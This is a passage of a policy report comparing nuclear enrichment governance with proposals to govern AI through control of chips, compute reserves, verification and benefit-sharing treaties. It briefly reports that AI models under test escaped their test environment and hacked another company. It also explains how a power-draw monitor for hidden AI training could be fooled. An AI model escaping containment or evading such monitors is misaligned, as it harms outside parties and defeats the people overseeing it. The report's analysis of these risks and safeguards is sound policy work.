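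Evidence from individual decisions can be stronger, especially if a government had already taken steps towards a plant and then changed its mind. In the 1970s, South Korea tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The American ambassador, Richard Sneider, advised Washington to make clear that "far more than our nuclear support is at stake here", including the whole security relationship. South Korea cancelled the purchase in 1976. It had wanted the plant, so selection cannot explain the outcome. But the United States had put the alliance at risk, which gave it far more leverage than any fuel guarantee would have.

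Taiwan's ban is also more informative than the UAE's. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* lists Taiwan among the places that have used the ability to make a bomb as political leverage, so Taiwan gave up an option it had once valued when it made its promise. Taiwan too depends heavily on the United States for its defence.

### Whether latent capability makes a country safer

How much a government would want in exchange for its latent capability depends on how much it thinks that capability is worth. Researchers have tried to measure the capability's value using data on past conflicts and have reached different conclusions.

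Much of this work uses the list of plants that Fuhrmann and Tkach compiled. They started with the 69 countries that had built a research reactor and searched public records for enrichment and reprocessing plants. They required at least two independent sources for each plant. For the period from 1939 to 2012, they found 241 plants in 31 countries. Ten of those countries went on to build nuclear weapons. About 60% of the plants had some military purpose, and 21 countries built at least one in secret. Only 20 plants had owners from more than one country, and 16 of those were in Europe or belonged to Urenco.

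Fuhrmann and Tkach then tested whether these plants protected their owners. For each year from 1945 to 2000, they checked whether one country in a pair had started a military dispute with the other. A country with latent capability was nearly 40% less likely to be the target, with other measured factors held constant. Such countries also seemed more likely to start disputes, but that result lost statistical significance once the researchers accounted for active weapons programmes. The researchers called their findings "far from definitive". One weakness is that the test counted any working plant as latent capability, giving a small laboratory the same weight as an industrial plant.

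Mehta and Whitlark, in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017), used a different research design and concluded that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". They found no significant evidence that latency made a country less likely to be the target of a violent dispute. The United States was more likely to impose sanctions on countries with latent capability, and those countries were more likely to start disputes.

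The disagreement is partly about which disputes to count, but both studies also have a selection problem. Some countries may start enriching because they feel threatened, which would make latent capability appear to put them in danger. Others may enrich because they are rich and have a powerful ally, as Germany, Japan and the Netherlands do, and latent capability would then appear to protect them. Statistical controls can reduce these distortions but are unlikely to remove them.

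Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, studies bargaining rather than deterrence and argues that a country seeking concessions from Washington can have too little latency or too much. Its threat to build a bomb is not believable if it is many years from having one, but others will doubt its promise to stop if it is very close. Volpe (2023), in *Leveraging Latency*, concludes that some countries have used latency to win concessions from superpowers but that many others have tried and failed.

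Fuhrmann (2024), in *Influence Without Arms*, extended the list to 33 countries and about 250 sites. To deal with selection more directly, he matched pairs of rival countries in which one acquired an enrichment or reprocessing plant with similar pairs in which neither did, and compared how their relations changed afterwards. He measured relations by how similarly the rivals voted at the United Nations between 1946 and 2010.

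The rivals' positions moved 8–12% closer together over at least the next six years if the country was not racing to build a bomb, but 10–32% further apart if it was. Fuhrmann also found that countries that were not racing for a bomb had fewer international crises, and that American allies among them eventually received more US troops. Countries that were racing faced a considerable risk of preventive attack.

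This partly reconciles the earlier studies, because an average over both kinds of country could be positive or negative depending on the mix. But the result relies on the researcher's judgement about which programmes were restrained. UN votes are also an indirect measure of influence, and rivals may vote more alike for reasons unrelated to centrifuges.

Fuhrmann and Volpe still disagree about how close to a bomb a country should be. Fuhrmann thinks being closer generally helps if others believe the country will stop, while Volpe thinks closeness itself makes a promise to stop hard to believe.

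Other studies have examined how the effects of latent capability vary with the type of plant or government. Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark (2022), in *Atomic Ambiguity*, found that openly declared laboratory-scale plants were correlated with cooperative overtures from the United States. *When personalism matters* (2024; *Cooperation and Conflict*, March 2026 issue) found that among countries with latent capability, those under the personal rule of a dictator were more likely to start conflicts.

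*What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) concludes that Iran's ability to build a bomb quickly failed to deter major attacks by Israel and later the United States, and that Iran became less secure between 2023 and 2025 as its capability grew. Iran's case fits Mehta and Whitlark's findings, but it also fits Volpe's warning about having too much latency and Fuhrmann's about countries believed to be racing for a bomb, so it cannot show which of them is right. Fuhrmann (2026), in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, still considers Germany, the Netherlands and Japan well placed to benefit from latent capability. All three are American allies, so it is hard to tell how much protection their plants add.

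### What a government would want in return

Fuel guarantees are worth little compared with these possible benefits. Enrichment for one large reactor costs about $25 million a year, so forty years of free enrichment would be worth about $1 billion. A guarantee is worth less, because the customer still pays for the fuel. If there were a 1% chance each year of a cut-off that would stop the reactor for a year and cost $400 million in lost electricity, the guarantee would be worth about $4 million a year. That may be enough for a government that only wants electricity, but it is a poor substitute for a latent weapons capability that a government believes will prevent an invasion.

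How much a government demands for giving up latency depends on how useful it believes latency is, even if it is wrong. If Mehta and Whitlark are right, latency brings sanctions and no protection, so a well-informed government should be willing to give it up for little in return. But Fuhrmann examined ten countries and found that many leaders thought latency was useful. According to a secret Brazilian document from 1978, for example, it increased the country's bargaining power. A government that believes this will ask for a lot until something changes its mind. The attacks on Iran may persuade some governments that latency is dangerous and others that Iran should have built a bomb sooner.

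An American ally would naturally want a stronger promise of defence in return for renunciation. Fuhrmann recommends troop deployments, joint exercises and public support to keep allies from moving towards weapons. The United States can offer these to South Korea far more easily than to Iran, which would want credible protection against the United States. In April 2025, before the war, Fuhrmann argued that Iran would probably never agree to end enrichment permanently. He thought a deal would have to leave Iran some capacity, with inspections strict enough to show that it was not rushing to build a bomb.

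A state's demands in return for renouncing enrichment also depend on its neighbours' nuclear programmes. Brewer (2026), in *Iran's Nuclear Tightrope Between Power and Peril*, gives Saudi interest in enrichment as an example of how Iran's progress can encourage others in the region. If that is right, Saudi Arabia would ask for less with Iran's programme under firm limits, and negotiating with each country separately is likely to require more concessions than a regional settlement.

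Countries usually demand less for renouncing enrichment before they have anything to give up, as the contrast between the UAE and Iran suggests. But offering better terms to countries that have a plant, or even a credible interest in one, gives others a reason to acquire the same bargaining position. Saudi Arabia held out and got easier terms than the UAE.

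## How AI computing power compares with enriched uranium

Some researchers who want governments to agree on limits to artificial intelligence (AI) propose enforcing them by controlling computing power, or compute, which they often compare with enriched uranium. Developers train a large AI model by running vast amounts of data through thousands of specialised chips, which gradually adjust the numbers, known as weights, that determine how the model behaves. Running the finished model takes far less computing for each task, but a popular service still needs many chips. Governments can count chips and block their sale because chips are physical objects made in a few factories, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are files that people can copy and send anywhere.

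In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) drew a "suggestive analogy" between compute and uranium. They argued that compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI because large data centres are conspicuous, owners can keep others from using their chips, compute is easy to measure, and very few companies control some steps of production. Their appendix compares the path from ore to enriched uranium with the path from raw materials to AI models, in which factories make chips and developers use them to train models below or above some level of capability.

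The parallel between AI computing power and enriched uranium is inexact, because uranium is the material being processed, while chips do the processing. A chip is more like a centrifuge, a data centre is more like an enrichment plant, and the trained model is the counterpart of enriched uranium. The fuel bank in Kazakhstan supplies enriched uranium without giving customers access to centrifuges, but a reserve of compute would let customers use the machines. It would therefore be more like a shared enrichment plant than a fuel bank.

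| | Low-enriched uranium | AI computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Keeps indefinitely in a cylinder | Chips keep, but nobody can store unused chip time |
| Lifetime | Fuels the same reactor equally well decades later | Newer chips overtake it within a few years |
| Suppliers | Four companies had about 97% of the enrichment market in 2010 | One company makes almost all the advanced chips |
| Verification | Weighing, sampling, seals and cameras | Counting chips, measuring power use, repeating declared work |
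| Peaceful or dangerous | The share of uranium-235 gives a good indication | The same chips can do both |
| Copying the product | Impossible | A trained model is a file |

### Who can supply chips

According to a count cited by Sastry and colleagues, each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Some steps in making AI chips depend on a single company.

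A few companies still dominated AI chip production in 2026, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. Chip design is also concentrated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity and that Google's and Amazon's chips provide much of the rest.

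Refusing to sell should therefore work better for chips than for centrifuges, at least for now. If Kemp is right, nearly any state can build a basic centrifuge unaided. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could build a secret factory for the most advanced AI chips today, because it would be too big and complex to hide. A buyer cut off from American technology also currently has fewer alternatives than a utility that loses its uranium supplier, though Egan (2025) warns in *Global Compute and National Security* that Chinese investment could eventually create a supply chain outside American control.

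### A reserve that shrinks

Suppose an international body bought chips equal to 1% of a year's worldwide sales, measured by computing power, and kept them for countries that lost their supply. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth in the computing power of chips sold at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued, the reserve after t years would equal

1% ÷ 2.5ᵗ

of a year's sales. That is 0.4% after one year, 0.16% after two and about 0.01% after five. To stay at 1%, the body would have to buy 0.6% of the world's new computing power every year, even if none of its old chips failed. The IAEA bought its 90 tonnes of uranium once, and they will still provide the same three reloads in 2036.

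Growth may slow. According to Epoch AI, it was about sixfold in 2023, with signs of a further slowdown since 2024 that are not statistically significant. But even if sales grew only 1.5-fold a year, the reserve would shrink to 0.44% in two years.

The chips would become more useful in the meantime, because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same hardware. Egan reports that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, after two years the reserve could train a model that would have taken eight times as much compute at the start. That might satisfy a hospital or university, but it would not satisfy a government that wants to keep up with the leading countries, because those countries would also have the better methods, along with far more new chips.

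This progress is a problem for inspectors because a chip stockpile that is harmless today may be enough for a dangerous model in a few years. If enrichment improved at the same rate, the 5,400 SWU needed for one bomb would fall to 675 in two years, and the IAEA would have to keep tightening its rules.

A reserve of chips would also be awkward to run. Leaving the chips idle would waste most of their useful life, so the body would probably rent them out and then have to take them back from customers whenever a country made a claim.

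### Telling one use from another

An inspector can tell reactor fuel from weapons material by measuring the proportion of uranium-235 in it, but no similar measurement separates harmless from dangerous computing. Operators can use the same data centre to run a model for customers during the day and train a new one at night.

The connections between chips offer one way to distinguish training an AI model from running one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, points out that training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections. Slow cables would therefore restrict a data centre to running models. But an owner who expelled the inspectors could presumably replace the cables, much as the operators of a centrifuge plant can re-pipe their cascades.

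Another option is a chip that can run models but is very bad at training them. This would be the closest equivalent to low-enriched uranium, because a customer could own and use it freely without coming much closer to a forbidden model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that such chips are one to four years away. Some chips already on sale are specialised for running models, but owners could probably use some of them for training without much effort.

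Running a model can be dangerous too, for instance if the model carries out cyberattacks. The US government's November 2026 rule on remote access to chips is meant to restrict both training and running advanced models. It exempts systems that recommend products or posts to users, so it partly distinguishes uses by their purpose.

Inspectors can also measure the chips' electricity use. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current flowing into an Nvidia chip while it did permitted work, then had software flag anything that looked different. The method caught nearly all the hidden training, including training disguised in five ways. But an operator who secretly trained a model while the inspectors made their reference recording could defeat the monitor without setting off an alarm. The test also used a single chip and a small model, so it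 is only an early sign that the method might work in a large data centre.

All this helps only at sites inspectors know about. Chips are not radioactive, so radiation detectors at ports and borders will not find them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

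Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. If only 1% of the 3.36 million chips were held secretly, they could fill three sites of about that size. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites will be the first part of verification to fail as dangerous models come to need less compute. Small centrifuge plants are similarly hard for nuclear inspectors to find, though the enrichment work needed for a bomb does not keep falling.

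### Latent capability in AI

A country has latent capability in AI if it could quickly train or run a forbidden model on chips it holds for ordinary business. Any country with large commercial data centres would have some latent capability by this definition. Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI compute probably goes to uses other than the most advanced models, so owners could redirect a great deal of capacity. They would mainly have to load different software, although the chips would also need fast enough connections.

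The draft treaty uses the nuclear term "breakout time" for the period between a group's first attempt to create superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and its success. Destroying chips would lengthen that period, but the drafters would rather let people keep using them under monitoring, because they think monitoring is feasible and the chips are valuable.

Breakout time could also shrink while everyone obeys the agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival countries that both keep installing chips. At first, the trailing country would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen level. Two years later it would need only 5.74 months, so the leader would have less time to discover the cheating and respond. In Gan's example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating stops being worth its cost after about 19 months, or almost 32 if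 monitoring costs half as much.

These figures are illustrative. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, while Epoch AI's estimate for chip sales implies about nine months, which would make the deadline later. The basic problem would remain, as it would in a nuclear agreement that banned enrichment above 5% but let both sides keep adding centrifuges.

Copying a trained AI model has no real nuclear counterpart. Someone who obtains the model's weights can skip the training, while a state that has reactor fuel still needs centrifuges to make bomb material from it. Sastry and colleagues considered this a significant limit to their analogy, because published information about nuclear weapons has often not been enough to build a weapon.

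Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. In October 2026, the best of these models was six to seven months behind the leading private ones in cyber skills, according to Epoch AI. Developers can also train a new model on the answers of an existing one, which takes a fraction of the compute. Controlling chips therefore limits who can train the next model and how many copies of current ones people can run, but it cannot withdraw a model that is already public.

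### Compute as a remote service

A compute provider can keep its chips in its own data centre, give customers access over the internet, and end that access in minutes. A nuclear fuel supplier that changes its mind has to get its uranium back from another country, and a reactor can run for months on the fuel already in its core.

The US government has begun to use this form of control. Under earlier rules, Chinese companies could not import advanced American chips without a licence, but they could rent them in other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security closed this gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide "significant" compute to companies based in China or other countries under a US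 arms embargo.

The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Satellites could not show who is renting 760 chips, so the rule requires data centres and exporters to investigate their customers.

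The rule also applies to chips that Americans have already sold. If a foreign data centre starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold, it needs a licence. A data centre that was already doing so before the rule must obtain a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions". It is too early to know how many data centres will comply, but the United States is claiming control over the use of its chips long after they leave the country.

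The same power gives customers a reason for doubt. They cannot stockpile remote computing the way a utility can keep spare fuel. They also depend on both the company that runs the data centre and the government that controls the chip technology.

The terms can change quickly, as they did when the November rule took effect within days of its release. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American-owned company and reports are filed. Washington chose these five countries because it thought buyers there were more likely to pass chips on, and the Commerce Secretary can add others.

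A government that gave up training its own models in return for remote access would have to trust every future American administration not to add it to such a list. Iran at least kept its shares in Eurodif when France refused it uranium, whereas a customer cut off from a remote service would have nothing. Egan reports that even close American allies have called for AI compute from outside the United States. Having chips on their own soil would make these allies more secure, but it would also give them latent capability. Low-enriched uranium is a compromise, since a customer can store it for years but still needs an enrichment plant to make a bomb. Compute will have no good equivalent unless someone develops chips that can run models but not train them.

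### Whether the comparison misleads

Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) argued that the two technologies were too different for one to guide policy on the other. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Horowitz and Kahn give three reasons. First, AI has uses throughout the economy, while nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. Second, AI has no ingredient that governments can withhold as they can plutonium and enriched uranium, because smugglers have taken many advanced chips to China, Chinese firms may catch up, and better algorithms reduce the need for chips. Third, even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while AI becomes more valuable gradually as it improves. Horowitz and Kahn prefer to rely on standards bodies like those for aviation and telecommunications.

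Horowitz and Kahn's second reason overstates how easy uranium is to control. Many countries have uranium ore, and a state with centrifuges can enrich it. Advanced chips are currently harder than enriched uranium to make without foreign help. Their third reason applies to finished weapons, but most of the nuclear schemes were about latent capability, which is also a matter of degree. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, though they consider this unproven. An agreement to prevent superintelligence would be aimed at that possibility.

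The two sides agree more than their conclusions suggest. Horowitz and Kahn think export controls give a country some time before its competitors catch up. Sastry and colleagues expected better hardware and software to erode controls on compute, and suggested that they might affect when a capability spreads more than whether it does. The two sides disagree mainly about how to use that time. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that tighter chip controls would preserve the option of using them later to support an international inspection agency. FIIA's *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, a Finnish briefing paper, also finds some value in the nuclear comparison, particularly as a warning about arms races.

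The first reason, AI's wide range of uses, is the strongest, especially for any attempt to reward countries for restraint. The UAE lost little by giving up enrichment because it only wanted electricity and could buy the fuel. A country that gave up large-scale training would be limiting a technology that its companies, hospitals and armed forces may all want, and would probably ask for much more in return.

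## Proposals to share computing power in return for restraint

Researchers have drafted several agreements that would give a country chips, computing time or the use of finished models if it accepted limits on its own AI development. No government has adopted one. Other proposals would have countries pool their chips to build "frontier" models, the most advanced of their time. This would increase the number of countries that can build such models.

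### Chips for countries that accept inspection

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, sets out the most detailed plan in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. A new International AI Agency would develop standards for large training runs and check that governments enforced them. Under a second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large numbers of the most advanced chips to any country the agency had not found compliant. Belfield took the idea from Article III of the NPT, which makes safeguards a condition of nuclear exports.

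A member would have to regulate large training runs, keep records of its chips and let inspectors check them. In return it could go on buying chips. It could still train frontier models, but only under supervision.

The threat of a cut-off would be powerful because chips go out of date too quickly for a country to stockpile them. The agreement would need active help only from the places that dominate chip production: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. They would first set up a registry of chips, which could begin with reports from just six companies, and then add random audits and security features built into the chips. They would withhold chips from countries outside the inspection system only in the last stage.

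Belfield expects some countries to smuggle chips, build their own chip industries or look for training methods that need less compute. Critics might also call the agreement unfair, as they do the NPT, for dividing countries into two classes. But any country could qualify by changing its behaviour, so the plan resembles the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2011 criteria more than Bush's 2004 ban. It also shares the weakness of those criteria, because a government that wanted latent capability could pass every inspection while buying as many chips as it liked.

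Belfield also proposes that the United States, its allies and large technology companies jointly buy a computing cluster and train a frontier model on it. The allies would contribute money, chips, researchers and energy. The cluster would be in the United States. The US government would probably make the main decisions after consulting the others, who could withdraw if they disagreed.

Members could use the joint model over the internet, or licensed organisations in each country could receive a copy. Belfield compares the second option to a central enrichment plant that sends low-enriched uranium to power stations under IAEA supervision. The comparison makes the plan look safer than it is, because low-enriched uranium needs further enrichment before it can be used in a weapon, while a copy of the model can be used as it is.

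If the project went well, chipmakers would sell their newest chips to it first, and perhaps to nobody else. Members' own companies would then have to join the project or settle for smaller models. Belfield would exclude China because he thinks the risk of espionage is too high.

### Benefits for countries that hold back

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), named after Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech, proposes a wider choice of rewards. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits and stop outsiders from undercutting them, partly through export controls. The countries that gained most from AI would pay for the sharing, and the others could choose subsidised use of models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing time, training or cash.

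O'Keefe warns against rewards that a country could keep after breaking the agreement, such as chips or a copy of a model. Remote access would avoid this problem, but only because the supplier could cut the customer off.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to describing a direct trade of benefits for restraint. Leading AI countries could promise others a share of the profits and useful technology, so that those countries would gain more by cutting their own AI programmes than by racing to catch up. The bargain could fail if the leading countries broke their promise, leaving the others more dependent than before, or if shared technology helped a lagging country so much that it decided to race after all.

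Such a bargain could fail if the country doubts the supplier's word or if the benefit would also help it race. Suppose a country values winning the race at 100, has a 5% chance of winning and would spend 2 on trying. Racing is then worth 3 to it, so a guaranteed benefit worth 4 would persuade it to stay out. If it sees only a 50% chance that the supplier will keep its word, the benefit is worth 2 and the country races. If the benefit includes chips that would double its chance of winning, racing is worth 8, and even a guaranteed benefit of 4 is too little.

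Other proposals give less detail about the reward. Under *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), countries would agree only to "collaborate on establishing measures" to share the benefits of safe AI. The review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that sharing resources could attract countries that are not at the forefront of AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would limit the size of training runs while letting people keep using current AI. Its members would mainly gain the assurance that their rivals had stopped too.

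Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues for an agency like the IAEA that would give countries access to supervised compute and withdraw it from violators. Gomes argues that restrictions alone drive people to smugglers and unsupervised suppliers, while subsidised computing in monitored data centres would keep more of them where auditors can see their work. That is a good reason to pair any restrictions with an offer, but it doesn't show that the offer would persuade a government to give up training.

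None of these proposals guarantees a country a fixed amount of compute for renouncing frontier training. Negotiators would still have to settle how much compute the country would get, for how long, and what would happen if the supplier stopped providing it.

Unconditional aid could make that bargain harder to strike. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends expanding public computing centres for developing countries, with priority for projects in the public interest. According to *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a global fund for AI. Such schemes may be worthwhile for other reasons, but a government that can get enough compute from them has less reason to accept limits in return for more.

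### Pooling compute to build frontier models

In November 2025, Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a memo by Abecassis, Barry and colleagues that urges mid-sized economies to build frontier models together. It argues that countries that adopt American or Chinese systems become dependent on governments that can cut them off, while those that avoid these systems fall behind economically and militarily.

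Members would contribute money, computing centres, data and researchers, and receive licences to use the joint models, possibly in proportion to what they put in. The memo projects that in 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and a leading cluster $20.6 billion, though it warns that these figures are unreliable. Ten countries could fund such a cluster by paying about $2 billion each.

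The partnership would commit to responsible development, but it would not ask members to limit training. It is meant to give them an ability that none could afford alone. It would still depend on American chips, as Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge, so the United States could slow or stop the project by refusing export licences.

*Access is Not Safety*, a paper by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, made the case again in August 2026. It was published by the Alva Myrdal Centre, a nuclear disarmament research centre at Uppsala University, and used a recent cut-off as an example. On 2 June the American company Anthropic opened Claude Mythos 5, a model with advanced cyber skills, to European organisations including NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency. Ten days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off every foreign national. The government lifted the order on 1 July, after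 the reason it had given proved exaggerated.

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey also argue that even reliable access would not make AI safe. In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked into another company. Customers have no say in how a developer trains and tests its models, whereas members of a partnership would. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey concede that a partnership would not automatically favour safety, and that Europe has only about a tenth as much working AI compute as the United States. New methods let data centres in different countries train one model together, but nobody has shown that the most attractive ones work for the largest models.

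Their point about access is convincing, and it applies to every plan that offers a remote service in exchange for restraint. A partnership is a weaker answer to the safety problem. Its members would control one more frontier model but none of the existing ones, and the new competitor might push the leading companies to move faster. The partnership could reduce risk if its members used their position to negotiate limits with the United States and China, which might take them more seriously than countries that only buy AI.

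| Proposal | What members put in | What they receive | What they give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | Rules for large training runs, chip records, inspections | The right to import advanced chips | Unsupervised frontier training |
| Allied project (Belfield) | Money, chips, researchers, energy | Use of a joint model, perhaps a copy | In time, separate frontier projects |
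| Chips for Peace (O'Keefe) | Safety rules, export controls and, from the main winners, funding | Models, computing time, training or cash | Frontier work that fails common safety standards |
| Draft treaty on superintelligence | Tracking of chips | Continued use of current AI, and assurance that rivals have stopped | Training above a limit |
| Partnership of mid-sized economies (Abecassis and colleagues) | Money, chips, data, researchers | Licences to joint models | No training |

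### American chips in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have already accepted conditions in return for American chips. The conditions mostly concern China and security, and do not bar either country from training frontier AI models.

The first arrangement dates from April 2024, when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, a government-aligned Emirati AI company. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) describes how it works. G42 owns the data centres, and Microsoft runs its own cloud service inside them. A binding agreement commits both companies to follow American export law and prevent diversion of the technology. A joint committee is meant to meet every quarter, and disputes can go to arbitration in London. The companies also considered a "vault within a vault" to isolate the chips and model weights, which would closely resemble a black box plant.

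In May 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a much larger project, a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi built by G42 and operated with American companies. The UAE promised strict measures against diversion and closer checks on customers. Only large American cloud companies and other approved providers may use the compute, though they can sell services to customers across the region.

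Chavez reports a preliminary agreement under which the UAE could receive up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Ownership would be split, with about 400,000 going to American companies operating there and 100,000 to G42's own systems. Chavez expected the export licences to ban Chinese technology and staff, require records of how the chips are used, and let American inspectors visit. As of October 2025, the two governments had not settled the details, and the campus had no binding agreement like Microsoft's.

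The UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in American data centres, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). It gave up a supplier and some of its money, whereas in its 2009 nuclear agreement it gave up a technology. The US government's November 2026 rule starts to restrict remote access for Chinese companies at roughly 760 H100 chips. G42 is expected to receive more than 130 times that number in a single year, and its chips are newer and faster. If the deliveries go ahead, the UAE will gain a large latent capability in AI.

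Saudi Arabia planned to have more direct control. Humain, a company owned by its sovereign wealth fund, would run a first batch of 18,000 Nvidia chips itself, and Saudi officials described them as a national asset for training the country's own models. Amazon would operate a separate site with Humain. Chavez found no public security agreement for either project, although export licences could impose conditions similar to those expected in the UAE. As in the nuclear agreements, Saudi Arabia seemed to be getting looser terms than the UAE.

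American analysts have worried about how much compute the Gulf will have. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, supported building data centres there with safeguards to keep the host countries from overtaking the United States. The hosts' capability could still grow every year, as long as it stayed behind that of the United States.

The war with Iran also showed that data centres in the Gulf are vulnerable to attack. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named the Abu Dhabi campus as a possible target. The Straits Times reported in September that the UAE would probably spread the campus's later phases across the country and might put some facilities underground. That would protect the chips from missiles but make them harder for satellites and inspectors to track. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction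 milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that the first two buildings, with 200 megawatts of capacity, are finished and that the owner is preparing them for use.

### Four nuclear designs applied to chips

A compute reserve for countries that lose their supply would have to provide working capacity within days, because its customers would have no stock of their own. An international body could own the chips, but American export rules might still apply to them, and the country hosting the data centre could cut the power. Nuclear fuel banks face a similar problem with "flagged" uranium, which carries conditions set by a supplier country. The IAEA avoided it by insisting on material free of conflicting conditions, but a buyer would struggle to find advanced chips on those terms.

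The reserve would face a gap similar to the one in fuel fabrication. European organisations that lost Mythos in June 2026 could not have run it on borrowed chips because they did not have the model's weights, though they could have run a public model with weaker cyber capabilities. A useful reserve would therefore need contracts for models as well as chips, but the developers of the best models might be subject to the same government's orders as the supplier that had cut the country off.

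The partners in a jointly owned cluster would need a guaranteed share of computing time, or of the finished model, that would hold even if they fell out with the host. In Belfield's version the United States is the host and would have the main say, so the first failure would probably resemble what happened at Eurodif, where Iran kept its shares but lost the service. The Oxford-led partnership would spread its facilities over several countries, which would give any single host less power. But more people in more places would have access to the model, and one of them could copy it, much as Khan took Urenco's designs. Belfield mentions Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union.

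Chips might offer a protection against seizure that centrifuges lack. According to Belfield, engineers are developing chips that slow down or stop unless a digital certificate is regularly renewed. Another design would physically prevent a large training run from starting until every partner had approved it. Urenco's governments hold a similar veto, but only on paper. If these devices resisted tampering, a host that seized the cluster would gain little. But whoever issues the certificates could also cut off a partner that had done nothing wrong, so each partner would want a say in issuing them.

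If exporters instead refused to sell, they would have to ensure that no important chip producer sold them anyway and that nobody rented out the same chips over the internet. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff drafted the treaty on superintelligence, argues that a coalition controlling chips, chip factories and cloud services could make a halt work without every country joining. That is plausible while so few companies can make the chips, but the main exporter may not follow its own rule.

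The United States has already abandoned one such rule. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published a regulation that sorted every country into one of three groups for chip sales, with almost no restrictions on a few close allies. The Trump administration rescinded it. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the rule was due to take effect on 15 May, and that day Trump was in Abu Dhabi to unveil the new campus. A refusal to sell would thus probably fail first through exceptions for valuable customers, as the gold standard did.

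Smuggling would come next. Gomes cites an American case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is over 5,000 chips, far too few to train a frontier model quickly by current standards.

A pledge not to train AI models above a compute limit would need a guarantee that the limit stayed meaningful. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, as Egan reports, the parties would have to lower the limit by about 65% a year to keep the permitted ability constant, and they would have to negotiate each cut. The UAE's ban on enrichment needs no such adjustment. A country with large data centres could also break the pledge with chips it already owned.

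If the pledge applied only to countries behind the leaders, it would face the selection problem. Countries with no prospect of building a frontier model would sign, while those with a good chance would refuse or ask for much more, so the signatures would change little. Countries asked to sign could also complain, as South Africa's ambassador did about nuclear weapons, that the leaders were asking for restraint without accepting it themselves. The draft treaty on superintelligence avoids this by binding the United States and China, but a rival that is behind then has to trust the leader to stop, which is the difficulty that defeated the Baruch Plan.

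### Whether more countries would accept

The scarcity of advanced chips is the best reason to expect that countries would accept offers of computing power more readily than they accepted the nuclear offers. A country that refused a fuel guarantee could buy the same fuel from several competing companies, but it might find no equivalent elsewhere if it refused an offer of chips. Gomes cites a 2024 study that found public cloud centres with AI chips in only 30 countries. The United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's AI clusters.

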